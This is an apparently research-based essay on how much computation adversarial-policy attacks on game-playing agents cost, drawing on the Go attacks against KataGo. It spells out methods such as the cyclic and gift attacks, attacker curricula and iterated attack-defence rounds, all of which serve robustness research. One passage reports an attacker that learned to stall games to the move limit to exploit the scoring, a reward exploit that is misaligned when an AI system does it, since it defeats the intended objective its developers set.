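Even without noise, the gradient can be too small to learn from. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) studies a chain of $H+2$ states with four actions and one reward at the far end. If the agent chooses the correct action with probability below 1/4 in every state, the exact gradient is no larger than $(1/3)^{H/4}$ when the chain is long. For $H = 600$ that bound is about $10^{-72}$, far below the smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent. *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) also proves that the exact gradient vanishes when rewards are sparse, and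 uses this to argue for extra rewards that encourage exploration.

These results apply only to algorithms that follow the gradient. R-MAX and similar methods solve the same chain in a number of steps that grows polynomially with its length. Some of the interactions the attacker needs are therefore due to its learning algorithm, and a different algorithm could need fewer against the same victim.

### Sampling an unknown victim

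In the worst case, there is also a cost that no algorithm can avoid. Freezing the victim makes its reactions part of the attacker's unknown environment, so theorems about learning in an unknown Markov decision process apply to attacks too. Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs*, consider algorithms that, in any finite environment, find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible total reward with probability at least $1-\delta$. For every such algorithm there is an environment in which the average number of episodes $\tau$ satisfies

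$$\mathbb{E}[\tau] \ge \frac{1}{3456}\,\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

Here $H$ is the number of timesteps in an episode, $S$ the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. The agent can earn up to one point per timestep. The theorem requires some mild limits on its parameters, such as $\delta \le 1/16$.

The proof uses an environment designed to make its one good option as hard to find as possible. The agent can wait in a starting state up to a time limit, then moves down a branching tree and takes a final action that leads to a good or a bad state. The two states are equally likely for every combination of departure time, branch and action except one, which makes the good state slightly more likely. Nothing else in the environment indicates which combination that is. The equivalent in an attack would be a victim that errs slightly more often in one position, after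 one particular move, at one particular timestep.

This construction explains the terms in the bound. The agent has on the order of $H \times S \times A$ combinations to test, and it has to test each one about $(H/\varepsilon)^2$ times because a small difference in results takes many repetitions to detect. Multiplying the two gives $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$. The logarithm accounts for the extra repetitions needed for greater confidence.

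With $H = 100$, $S = 1{,}096$, $A = 3$, $\varepsilon = 4$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 178,000 episodes, or 17.8 million timesteps. An earlier step in the proof, before Domingues and colleagues simplify the constants, gives about 1.5 million episodes. The $H^3$ factor applies only if the environment can behave differently at each timestep. A victim without memory usually reacts the same way each time a position occurs. In that case $H^2$ replaces $H^3$, which lowers the bound in this example by a factor of about 100, ignoring changes in the constant.

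Better algorithms can't do much about the bound. *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that matches the $H^3$ version up to a constant factor in some regimes. It stores separate estimates for every state and action, so it isn't practical for anything like Go.

The bound is nevertheless a poor predictor of how many interactions an attack will need. If $S$ is the number of positions in Go, the bound would rule out learning anything, yet the cyclic attacker needed only about a million games. In the hard environment, an agent cannot apply what it learns in one state to another, whereas neural networks routinely do. A victim that misjudges a ring of stones in one part of the board will probably misjudge it elsewhere.

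An attacker may not need the nearly perfect best response that the theorem requires. Winning 60 per cent of games may be enough, and any exploit that achieves this will suffice. If 100 of the 59,049 sequences in the ten-choice example worked, the average wait for a first win would fall to about 590 episodes. But Wang and colleagues point out that a victim trained by self-play will tend to have met the easy exploits already and learned to resist them. The remaining exploits are likely to be rarer than those in a less thoroughly trained network.

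The number of interactions also depends on the attacker's access to the victim. Being able to sample what happens from any chosen state doesn't improve the worst case much. Domingues and colleagues cite a 2012 result by Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, who proved a bound of similar form for agents with that ability. But a grey-box attacker can often read the victim's action probabilities directly. If it also knows the rules of the game, it can replace the many interactions needed to estimate those probabilities with one victim query per position.

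### What each interaction costs

The number of interactions has to be multiplied by a price. For an attack with $N$ interactions, the total cost is

$$C = N\,(c_{\text{sim}} + c_{\text{victim}}) + C_{\text{tuning}} + C_{\text{seeds}} + C_{\text{models}}.$$

The two terms in brackets are the computation needed to simulate one timestep and to choose the victim's action. The term $c_{\text{sim}}$ can also include the attacker's own computation. The other terms cover the search for good settings, repeated runs with different random seeds, and any auxiliary models, such as a network that imitates the victim.

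For the robots, the two computations together take about 6 milliseconds of one core's time. Training an auxiliary model could take more timesteps than training an attacker, since Wang and colleagues mention an earlier attack on continuous control policies that used tens of millions of timesteps just to learn to imitate those policies.

In Go, the victim's share of the computation can become very large. One evaluation of the strongest KataGo network takes about 48 times as much arithmetic as one evaluation of the attacker's much smaller network. Search increases the victim's share further. If the victim makes 150 moves in a game, it needs about 150 evaluations without search and up to 614,400 at 4,096 visits per move. KataGo reuses saved results, which typically reduces the computation in a search by 20 to 50 per cent, but playing with search still takes far more computation than playing without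 it.

Wang and colleagues published both the number of training games and the computation used, so the average cost of a game follows by division:

| | Training games | V100 GPU-days | V100-seconds per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass attacker | 91,800 | 20.4 | 19 |
| Cyclic attacker | 1.01 million | 2,223.2 | 190 |
| KataGo | 56.6 million | At least 15,881 | At least 24 |

Each of the cyclic attacker's games took nearly eight times as much computation as one of KataGo's training games, so the attacker used 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's training did, with under 2 per cent as many games. The pass attacker trained only against victims that didn't search, and each of its games took slightly less computation than one of KataGo's.

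The average of 190 seconds per game covers a wide range, because the cyclic attacker began against small networks without search and finished against large ones that searched heavily. If half of its games had taken 19 seconds each, the other half would have averaged about 361. Eliminating the faster half would have cut the number of games by 50 per cent but the computation by only 5 per cent. A method that saves games against easy opponents can therefore look very sample-efficient and still leave most of the computation in place.

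### Which remedy addresses which cause

An attacker can win its first game sooner if it starts from an earlier attacker, practises on weaker victims or is rewarded for exploring. Planning ahead or reading the victim's internal state can help it judge a move before the game ends. It can also learn how the victim reacts from fewer games by running the victim's network on chosen positions, or by learning to imitate the victim from its observed behaviour. Doing more of the training against victims that use little or no search reduces the compute needed per game.

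## Starting from an existing attacker

An attacker that beats one victim has already been through the long run of losses that comes before a first win. Someone attacking a second victim can reuse that attacker unchanged, or fine-tune it by continuing its training against the new victim. They can also start from an ordinary competent player, which has learned to play the game but not to exploit any particular victim's weakness.

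| Starting point | What it can save | What the two victims must share |
|---|---|---|
| Old attacker, unchanged | All further training | The game, and a weakness that the same play exploits |
| Old attacker, fine-tuned | Learning the game, and most of the wait for a first win | The game, and weaknesses similar enough for the attacker to win now and then |
| Ordinary competent player | Learning the game | Only the game |

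### Old attackers against new victims

Wang and colleagues tested their cyclic attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, on two other superhuman Go programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1 per cent) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5 per cent) against ELF OpenGo. Both programs searched heavily, with up to 40,000 visits per move for Leela Zero and 80,000 for ELF OpenGo. The attacker's tree search also predicted their replies using KataGo's network instead of each program's own network. The win rates may therefore understate how much these programs share KataGo's weakness.

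The attacker's 3.5 per cent win rate is poor for a finished attack but quite good for a starting point, because it wins about one game in 28, whereas a random network would almost never win. Measuring the rate took 142 games, compared with about a million to train the attacker.

Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program built on a vision transformer and used it as a victim. A vision transformer relates distant parts of the board directly, whereas KataGo's network builds up from small neighbourhoods. The unchanged cyclic attacker won 2.5 per cent of games against the new program at 512 visits. After 409 more GPU-days of training, the attacker won 78 per cent at 65,536 visits.

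An attacker can also become too specialised to transfer. For much of its training, Wang's pass attacker won over 90 per cent of games against both the latest KataGo and a much earlier checkpoint. By the end it almost always beat the latest version, but its win rate against the earlier one had fallen to about 22 per cent. The strongest attacker against one victim isn't necessarily the best one to try on the next, so it makes sense to keep some of the attacker's earlier checkpoints.

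Training against many victims from the beginning should reduce this specialisation. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning with Domain Randomization*, did this with attackers that distort the victim's observations. The same idea could work for adversarial policies. When the true observation is $s$, the victim receives

$$\tilde s = s + \epsilon \tanh(f_\theta(s)),$$

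where the network $f_\theta$ chooses the distortion and $\epsilon$ limits how far any reading can move. Training adjusts $\theta$ to minimise the average reward of a set of substitute victims. The attacker then faces a victim it has never met.

The substitutes controlled two simulated walking robots, with 21 variants of the physics, five reward functions, five action spaces, four learning algorithms and four network structures. Attackers trained on varied substitutes generally did more damage to unseen victims than those trained without the variation. They did worst when the unseen victim had learned from an unfamiliar reward function, which is plausible because a different reward can mean a different task.

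Pan and colleagues report the victims' final rewards but not how many interactions the attackers saved. Their method also requires someone to train the substitute victims. If each of the 39 variants needed its own victim, that would take 39 training runs per robot before the attack began. This could still be worthwhile for someone who can't practise against the real victim at all.

### A human learns the attack

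Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on Wang's team, studied the cyclic attacker's games and then played the strategy without any computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was the strongest available on a popular Go server, and also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. The attack goes like this:

1. Build a small group of stones and lure the victim into surrounding it, so that the victim's own stones form a ring.
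2. Surround the ring.
3. Finish the capture before the victim notices the danger.
4. Meanwhile, hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

Pelrine also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and others have since used the attack on ELF OpenGo and several other programs. A person can adapt the attack to a new opponent during a game, while the unchanged attacker has to rely on what it learned against KataGo.

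Some attacks were harder to copy. After KataGo's developer had trained it on cyclic positions, Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to reproduce one new variant at 512 visits. Another variant worked on the third attempt, at 4,096 visits. These are very few games against the new victim, but they were enough only because thousands of GPU-days had already been used to find the attacks, and because Pelrine already played Go very well.

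### Fine-tuning after KataGo was repaired

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker lost all 50 test games against the repaired network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days. The fine-tuned attacker used a slightly different version of the cyclic attack and won 47 per cent of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits.

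It is unclear whether fine-tuning an existing attacker saved compute. Against the unrepaired KataGo, an attacker trained from scratch had reached a 94 per cent win rate at 4,096 visits after 1,206 GPU-days. The fine-tuned attacker used almost as much additional compute and won half as often. But the repaired victim was probably harder to beat, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much the earlier training helped.

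Tseng and colleagues fine-tuned Wang's improved attacker for another 1,098 GPU-days, and it won 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits against a later KataGo network, from December 2023. Wu added positions from these games to KataGo's training, and the same attacker won only 3 per cent against the May 2024 network. Tseng and colleagues then went back to Wang's improved attacker and fine-tuned it for 293 GPU-days. This new attacker won 75 per cent of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56 per cent at 65,536.

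The two runs began from the same network, but the one against the more heavily defended victim used about a quarter as much compute and did better. Its attacker also beat the December 2023 network more often than the other attacker did at 65,536 visits (35 against 27 per cent), although it had not trained against that network. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the slower run had a needlessly long curriculum and happened to settle on a narrow version of the attack. A single fine-tuning run is evidently a noisy measure of how hard a victim is to beat.

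### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also wanted attacks that weren't cyclic, so they started from an early checkpoint of Wang's original run, the first that could beat KataGo without search. It had trained for only 164 GPU-days and hadn't learned the cyclic attack. After 1,697 more GPU-days of training against the December 2023 KataGo, it won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits with a completely different exploit.

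The exploit depends on the superko rule, which forbids moves that recreate an earlier board position. The attacker gets KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. KataGo then needs to capture one stone in return, but that capture is illegal because it would repeat an earlier position. Meanwhile, one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input marking the forbidden moves.

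The gift attack has a high win rate but limited use. It no longer works well slightly above 1,024 visits, and it never won against the original KataGo or the transformer program, even at four visits. Wu's new training positions reduced its win rate against the May 2024 KataGo from 91 per cent to zero, with no wins in 200 games.

Training also ran into an unexpected problem when the attacker learned to drag games out to the move limit, at which point the training program scored whatever was on the board. At one point 59 per cent of games ended this way. Tseng and colleagues first counted these games as losses, which reduced the share to 22 per cent, and then penalised them more heavily than any ordinary loss, which eliminated them.

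### Nine rounds of attack and defence

In the next experiment, Tseng and colleagues repeated the exchange nine times. In each round, they trained the victim on 82 per cent self-play and 18 per cent games against the latest attacker, then froze the victim and fine-tuned the attacker against it. Both players started each round with their weights from the previous one.

| Round | Defence, GPU-days | Attack, GPU-days | Most victim visits in attack training |
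|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

(The 238 is an estimate of what round 1 should have cost. A configuration mistake pushed the real figure to 703.)

The victim usually learned quickly to beat the latest attacker in more than 95 per cent of games at 256 visits. It has the easier job because it practises against the exact attack it has to stop, while the attacker has to find a new one. The attacker still needed a lot of compute in later rounds, despite its accumulated experience. It took 238 GPU-days to progress to a victim with 1,024 visits in round 1, but 1,005 GPU-days to reach one with 512 visits in round 9.

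The ninth attacker still won 59 per cent of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42 per cent at 65,536. It also won 36 per cent at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 KataGo, which it had never played. An attacker fine-tuned specifically against that network for 1,098 GPU-days won 65 per cent, so the ninth attacker achieved over half that win rate with no extra training.

Tseng and colleagues trained two more attackers to check whether the final victim could resist attackers from outside the nine rounds. One started from the early checkpoint and won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits, after using less than 5 per cent as much compute as the victim. The other started from Wang's finished cyclic attacker and won 91 per cent at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits they won only 4 and 5 per cent.

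### What the percentages include

Tseng and colleagues' table of attackers counts the compute used to train the starting network as part of the attack. That is sensible for someone who has to train everything from scratch, but anyone who already has the old attacker only needs to fine-tune it, which can take far less compute.

| Victim | Attacker's starting point | Fine-tuning, GPU-days (share of victim's training) | Total, GPU-days (share) | Win rate (victim's visits) |
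|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic attacker | 1,155 (4.5%) | 3,378 (13%) | 47% (4,096) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Early checkpoint | 1,697 (5.1%) | 1,865 (6%) | 91% (512) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Wang's improved attacker | 1,098 (3.3%) | 4,476 (13%) | 65% (4,096) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Wang's improved attacker | 293 (0.7%) | 3,671 (9%) | 75% (4,096) |
| Nine-round victim | Eighth-round attacker | 1,005 (3.6%) | 7,337 (26%) | 59% (4,096) |
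| Nine-round victim | Early checkpoint | 1,237 (4.4%) | 1,401 (5%) | 81% (512) |
| Nine-round victim | Cyclic attacker | 211 (0.7%) | 2,434 (9%) | 91% (512) |

The study's best-known figure seems to count compute differently. Tseng and colleagues say that fine-tuning raised the original attacker's win rate against a repaired KataGo from 0 to 92 per cent, using 8 per cent as much compute as the defence. They don't show the calculation, but 8 per cent is about what you get by dividing the 1,155 and 293 GPU-days of fine-tuning behind the May 2024 attack by the 18,412 GPU-days of KataGo training between the last network before the repair and the one of May 2024. That leaves out the 2,223 GPU-days for the original attacker, which would raise the share to about 20 per cent.

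Almost all of those 18,412 GPU-days also went on ordinary self-play. Only 0.08 per cent of games, rising to a few tenths of a per cent, began from the special positions. At 0.3 per cent, and assuming that these games used as much compute as any other, the defence itself took about 55 GPU-days. The fine-tuning would then have taken 26 times as much compute as the defence. The 8 per cent figure therefore shows that attacking KataGo takes little compute compared with developing it, but not compared with patching it.

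There's a similar problem with the nine-round victim. Its listed total of 28,296 GPU-days includes 6,332 for Wang's original attacker and the first eight rounds of attacks. The ninth attacker's total includes the same 6,332 GPU-days, so they are in both the numerator and the denominator of its 26 per cent share. If the victim's total covered only its own training, that share would be 33 per cent, and the share for the attacker from the early checkpoint would be 6.4 per cent instead of "less than 5 per cent". Counting the attacks as part of the defence is reasonable, since the defender needed them, but a share that includes them isn't directly comparable with the shares for KataGo's own networks.

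### Old habits and dead ends

A fine-tuned attacker tends to keep its earlier strategy. All nine rounds produced cyclic attacks, although the size and position of the ring changed. Tseng and colleagues carried over the previous attacker's training data along with its weights, to prevent overfitting at the start, but all of that data had dropped out within 132 million training steps in every round. The old data therefore doesn't explain why the attacks stayed cyclic. Either the strategy persisted in the weights or cyclic attacks were the easiest to find.

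Starting earlier leaves more room to find a new kind of attack, as the gift attack shows, but doesn't guarantee one. The early-checkpoint attacker trained against the nine-round victim ended up with another cyclic attack. Both early-checkpoint attackers also did badly against victims that used a lot of search, while most attackers with later starting points did well. There are too few runs to be confident about this pattern, and the attacker that started from Wang's finished network and trained against the nine-round victim is an exception to it.

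The persistence of old strategies matters most to a defender who wants to collect many different attacks. A human who knows how to stop one cyclic attack can almost certainly stop them all. The victim trained against nine in succession, but they apparently weren't varied enough for it to learn the danger common to all of them.

Fine-tuning can also get stuck. The attackers of rounds 5, 6 and 8 performed poorly against their victims at 16 visits or more, which made those victims look robust. The ninth attacker later beat all three victims, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues' best guess is that the earlier attackers had settled on the first strategy that worked a little and kept refining it. Those victims may also have taken longer to exploit, and two of the three attackers had fairly short runs.

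It's hard to know when to stop a run that has stalled. Wang's original cyclic attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high visit counts. In round 7, the win rate began rising faster just before the planned end of the run, so Tseng and colleagues extended it. The attacker from the early checkpoint levelled off after 1,401 GPU-days in total, and they couldn't tell whether it had reached its limit or was about to improve.

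### Starting from a competent player

Tseng and colleagues saw no early benefit from starting an attacker from the KataGo network it was supposed to beat, even though that network could already capture stones and hold territory. The attacker's win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point their other attackers had clearly improved. The researchers don't rule out later progress.

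Wang and colleagues had more success starting from a much weaker player, an early KataGo checkpoint with the same small network as their other attackers. They trained it against the version of KataGo patched with a hard-coded rule against passing too early. The attacker learned to set up a seki, a standoff in which whoever plays first loses stones. The correct response is to pass, but the rule usually prohibited passing, so the patched KataGo had to play and lose its stones. In one position, the ordinary KataGo passes and wins by 8.5 points, while the patched version plays on and loses by 25.5.

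The attacker lost to KataGo without the patch, so it had found a flaw in the patch and none in the original network. This result is useful to anyone planning to release the patched program but misleading for someone who wants to know whether KataGo's network has a weakness. Running the finished attacker against the unpatched victim takes little compute and shows whether the flaw is in the patch or the original network. Wang and colleagues did the same check on the cyclic attacker, which won 97.3 per cent of games without the patch at 4,096 visits.

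### How much did the head start save?

To measure how much compute fine-tuning saved, Tseng and colleagues would have had to train an attacker from scratch against the same victim with the same settings. They didn't do this for any of their defended victims.

The closest comparison is between their two outside attacks on the nine-round victim. One started from an early checkpoint, which accounts for only 12 per cent of that attacker's total compute, so the run is fairly similar to one from scratch. It took 1,237 GPU-days of fine-tuning to win 81 per cent of games at 512 visits. The other started from the finished cyclic network and took 211 GPU-days to win 91 per cent. Taken at face value, the better starting point reduced the additional compute by a factor of almost six, but this is one run of each kind, and the two had different training schedules. If training the starting networks is included,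 the attack from the early checkpoint used less compute, at 1,401 GPU-days against 2,434.

Comparisons with Wang's original attack provide weaker evidence. The early-checkpoint attacker reached a win rate above 60 per cent at 256 visits after 500 GPU-days in total, sooner than the original attacker did against the original KataGo. However, Tseng and colleagues had also improved the training settings, and they played 54 per cent of training games on the full-sized board instead of 35 per cent, so starting from an existing attacker may explain only part of the speedup.

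The missing control would settle a practical question. Suppose that a from-scratch attack on the May 2024 KataGo needed $S$ GPU-days to win 75 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. If $S$ is above 3,671, starting from Wang's improved attacker was cheaper even with every earlier stage included. If $S$ is between 293 and 3,671, it was cheaper only because that attacker already existed. For $n$ similar victims, with a starting attacker that costs $W$ and fine-tuning that costs $F$ each time, reuse pays off when

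$$W + nF < nS, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n > \frac{W}{S-F},$$

provided that $S$ is greater than $F$. With $W = 3{,}378$, $F = 293$ and an assumed $S$ of 1,500, the head start would pay for itself from the third victim onwards.

Research on solving games includes a relevant controlled comparison. Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO) in 2017. The method keeps a pool of policies for each player. In every round, it computes how the opponent should mix its existing policies, trains a best response to that mixture, and adds the response to the pool. Each round therefore needs a new training run against frozen opponents, much as an attacker needs new training each time the victim is repaired.

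Max Smith, Thomas Anthony and Michael Wellman (2021), in *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response*, reduce this cost by training only against the opponent's newest policy. They reuse what earlier rounds learned about the older ones. In its simplest form, the idea is to combine the action values learned against each opponent:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i p_i\, Q_i(s,a),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of facing opponent $i$ and $Q_i(s,a)$ is the expected total reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ against that opponent. Suppose stepping left is worth 1 against an opponent that appears 70 per cent of the time and −2 against one that appears 30 per cent of the time. Its combined value is 0.1, so it's slightly better than an action worth 0 against both. This can be too optimistic, because each $Q_i$ assumes that the player will know which opponent it faces from then on.

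The method needed substantially less simulation than standard PSRO to find solutions that were at least as good. But it saves simulation by not relearning opponents that haven't changed, and a repaired victim is a new opponent that the attacker still has to train against.

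## Training against weaker victims first

Researchers training the first attacker for a new game have no earlier one to reuse. Wang and colleagues were in this position, so they first trained their attackers against weaker versions of KataGo. A weaker victim loses more often, so the attacker gets rewards sooner. Once the attacker wins regularly, it moves on to a stronger victim. Timbers and colleagues likewise increased their victim's amount of search in steps.

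### The procedure

1. List the victims from weakest to strongest, and set the win rate that the attacker must exceed against each.
2. Train the attacker against the first victim, whose weights stay frozen.
3. Keep estimating the attacker's win rate from its recent games.
4. When the estimate passes the threshold, switch to the next victim. The attacker keeps its weights.
5. Stop when the attacker passes the threshold against the last victim, or when the budget runs out.

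Let $q_k$ be the attacker's chance of winning an episode when it first meets victim $k$, and $p$ the chance that an untrained attacker beats the last victim. With $K$ victims, the average number of episodes that the attacker spends waiting for first wins is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{q_k} \quad\text{instead of}\quad \frac{1}{p}.$$

Suppose an attacker trains against four victims in turn and wins one game in 20 when it first meets each of them. It then waits an average of 20 episodes for its first win against each victim, or 80 episodes in total. The attacker also needs practice at each stage to get from its first win to the threshold. But if an untrained attacker beats the last victim only once in 160,000 episodes, the curriculum can still save nearly all of that time.

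The saving depends on $q_4$ being much larger than $p$. If the attacker learns nothing from the first three victims that works on the fourth, it still has to wait 160,000 episodes, and the earlier practice only adds to that total. A curriculum therefore helps only if weak and strong victims fail in related ways.

### Two curricula for Go

KataGo suits this method because its developers have published checkpoints from its whole training history. Wang and colleagues could make the victim stronger by choosing a later checkpoint or by letting it search more.

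The pass attacker faced six checkpoints in order, numbered 127, 200, 300, 400, 469 and 505, all playing without search. It moved to the next one whenever its win rate passed 50 per cent. Wang and colleagues began with checkpoint 127 to save computation, since it was the strongest network of its size and took half as much arithmetic to run as the later ones. Checkpoint 127 had already trained on 42 per cent as much data as checkpoint 505.

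Even so, without search it lost every game to a program that played random legal moves and passed when a second pass would win, so an untrained attacker could presumably start winning almost at once. Checkpoint 505, the final victim, also lost 45 per cent of its games as Black to a program that made random moves near the edge of the board. The pass attacker might therefore have found its first wins against that checkpoint without a curriculum.

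Training the cyclic attacker was harder at the start. None of these simple programs did well against checkpoint 505 with the hard-coded rule against passing too early, even when that checkpoint played without search. Wang and colleagues began this curriculum with checkpoint 39, a network as small as the attacker's that had been trained on only 0.2 per cent as much data as checkpoint 505.

| Stages | KataGo checkpoints | Arithmetic per evaluation (attacker's network = 1) | Visits per move | Win rate needed |
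|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 39, 49, 63 | 1 | No search | 50% |
| 4–6 | 79, 99, 127 | 3, 10, 24 | No search | 50% |
| 7–11 | 200, 300, 400, 469, 505 | 48 | No search | 50% |
| 12–28 | 505 | 48 | 2, rising to 131,072 | 75% |

The stages without search took relatively little computation. The first attacker checkpoint that could beat KataGo's final network without search came after 227 million of the run's 545 million steps (42 per cent), but had used only 164 of the 2,223 GPU-days (7 per cent). Practice on weak networks may have made the attack possible, but speeding up that part of the curriculum could save at most about 7 per cent of the computation.

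The threshold also affects how much compute the later stages use. Tseng and colleagues usually required a win rate of 75 per cent, but raised this to 90 per cent for victims with many visits, typically 512 or more. If the compute needed for a game is proportional to the victim's visits, one game at 1,024 visits takes as much as two at 512. Staying at 512 is worthwhile as long as the attacker learns more from two games at 512 than from one at 1,024.

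### How the cyclic attack developed

A Go expert on Wang's team examined games from about ten points in the training run, five against each of four victims at each point. Early in the run, the attacker began beating checkpoint 39 but improved only slowly against the others. The expert found no consistent strategy in these games. The early KataGo networks simply seemed bad at counting liberties, the empty points next to a group of stones that keep it from being captured.

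By about 220 million steps, the attacker was regularly beating checkpoints 127 and 505 when they played without search. It now lured the victim into building a large group with few liberties, surrounded by single stones that the victim could capture. The victim often filled one of its own last two liberties to connect two groups, and lost the connected groups on the next move. The large group sometimes formed a ring, but usually didn't. This attack almost never worked against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

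The attacker mostly used the cyclic attack from about 270 million steps onwards, but it struggled against victims with search until nearly 500 million steps. The expert suspected that the capture came so soon after the victim's decisive mistake that a victim with search could foresee it. Later versions of the attack left more moves between the mistake and the capture.

Measurements on 25 of the attacker's wins in each of two match-ups fit this explanation. When an older version of the attacker beat KataGo with 1,600 visits, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win. When the finished attacker beat KataGo with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves. Six of the first 25 games had a gap of three moves, while none of the second 25 had a gap below five. KataGo also searched more in the second match-up, so part of the difference may arise because only well-hidden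 traps work against deep search.

### When weak and strong victims fail differently

The early attacks on checkpoint 39 didn't work well against checkpoints 127 and 505. Later attacks that beat 505 usually beat 127 as well, but not 39. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues trained one attacker against checkpoint 127 and another against 505. Each did better against the victim it had trained against, even though 505 is the stronger player.

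The attacker's win rate against checkpoint 39 began to fall at around 220 million steps. The expert explained that this weak network made more defensive moves when it was far ahead, and some of them happened to save the large group. A weak player can thus be harder to catch in a particular trap than a strong one, so ordering victims by playing strength may not order them from easiest to hardest for the attacker.

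Training against checkpoint 39 could still have taught the attacker general skills, such as holding territory and finishing a capture. The second attack was also similar enough to the cyclic attack that learning it could plausibly have helped the attacker find the cyclic one. Each exploit may therefore have been related to the next, even though the first and last had little in common.

An attacker trained against a weak victim can also learn an exploit that fails against stronger ones. KataGo tends to pass too early when it searches little, so the attacker may learn the pass attack, which stops working once the victim searches more. Tseng and colleagues therefore switched on the hard-coded passing rule whenever the victim had fewer than 100 visits. The rule made games longer, so in the run that produced the gift attack they also cut the maximum length of a full-sized game from 1,600 moves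 to 900.

### Steps that are too large, and curricula that are too long

In the same run, the attacker learned poorly when the victim's visit count rose too quickly. When the victim went straight from 4 visits to 8, the attacker's win rate dropped sharply and it made little progress. Tseng and colleagues added stages at 5, 6 and 7 visits. After about 700 GPU-days of fine-tuning, the curriculum moved from 128 to 256 visits too soon, and the attacker again learned poorly. They went back to 128 and the win rate recovered, apparently without lasting harm.

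A curriculum can also have too many stages, which may partly explain why the attack on the December 2023 KataGo network took so much longer than the attack on the May 2024 one. In the slower run, the attacker faced 17 successive networks because Tseng and colleagues kept switching to newer releases as they came out. At one point, unrepresentative samples of games led their program to overestimate the attacker's win rate and raise the victim to 1,024 visits, so they had to return it to 256. The faster run used the May 2024 network throughout and repeatedly doubled its visits, from 16 to 1,024.

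Training games and test games can also use different victim settings. During training, KataGo normally turns off one of its methods of choosing moves, although that method makes it play better. Tseng and colleagues found that this made the victims in training much weaker than those in testing, so an attacker could pass a 75 per cent threshold in training but fall short of it in a test. Partway through their runs, they changed the training settings to match the test more closely.

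Wang and colleagues compared two starting points for their attack on the repaired KataGo of May 2023. One attacker had already trained against an earlier repaired network, with up to 1,600 visits. The other began with the May network at one visit. The first reached a higher win rate, though Wang and colleagues don't say by how much. This suggests that training against an earlier network first helps, but that training also took computation, so the result doesn't show that this approach used less computation overall.

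### Predicting failures from an agent's earlier versions

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a network on records of failures by weaker versions of an agent, then used it to predict where the finished agent would fail. The tester chooses only the starting condition $x$, and the agent then runs the episode without an opponent. In a driving simulator, $x$ was the shape of the track, and a failure was a collision with a wall. In the other task, $x$ was the initial pose of a simulated humanoid robot, and a failure was a fall.

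If the tester knew the probability of failure from every starting condition, the fastest way to find a failure would be to run the agent repeatedly from the riskiest one. Estimating those probabilities from the finished agent alone is impractical because it fails so rarely. The median humanoid agent trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes and then failed about once in 110,000. Earlier versions failed much more often, and the developer already had records of their episodes. Uesato and colleagues used these records to train a model to predict failure. They took the last 150,000 training episodes for driving and the last 200,000 for the humanoid, leaving out the start of training, when the agents failed constantly.

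They explain the benefit with an idealised case. Let $\theta$ stand for the version of the agent, and suppose that its probability of failure splits into two factors:

$$f(x,\theta) = g(x)\,h(\theta).$$

Here $g(x)$ measures how dangerous the starting condition is, and $h(\theta)$ how prone that version is to fail in general. For an early version $\theta_1$ and the final version $\theta_2$, the ratio of their failure rates is

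$$r = \frac{h(\theta_1)}{h(\theta_2)}.$$

If the predictor needs a fixed number of failures to learn $g$, it learns $r$ times faster from the early version. For example, suppose the early version fails once in 1,100 episodes and the final version once in 110,000, so $r = 100$. Collecting 50 failures then takes about 55,000 episodes with the early version and 5.5 million with the final one.

The tester learns little about $h(\theta_2)$ from the early version, but doesn't need to know its value to find a failure. If $g$ is four times as high for one pose as for another, the first pose is better to try whatever the value of $h(\theta_2)$. A predictor that overestimates every risk tenfold is therefore still useful for choosing poses, because it ranks them in the same order.

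The ranking goes wrong if the versions fail in different ways. Suppose the early robot falls when it starts in a crouch, while the final one handles crouches but falls from twisted poses. The predictor would direct testing toward crouches. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method isn't enough in such cases.

Real failures never split so neatly into two factors, so the researchers trained a neural network to predict the risk of failure from both $x$ and $\theta$. To look for a failure, they drew 1,000 random tracks or 10,000 random poses, ran the agent on the track or from the pose with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The table gives the median across five agents of the average number of episodes needed, with the range in brackets.

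| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 1,000 (200–2,700) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |
| Failure predictor | 5 (3–11) | 33 (19–56) |
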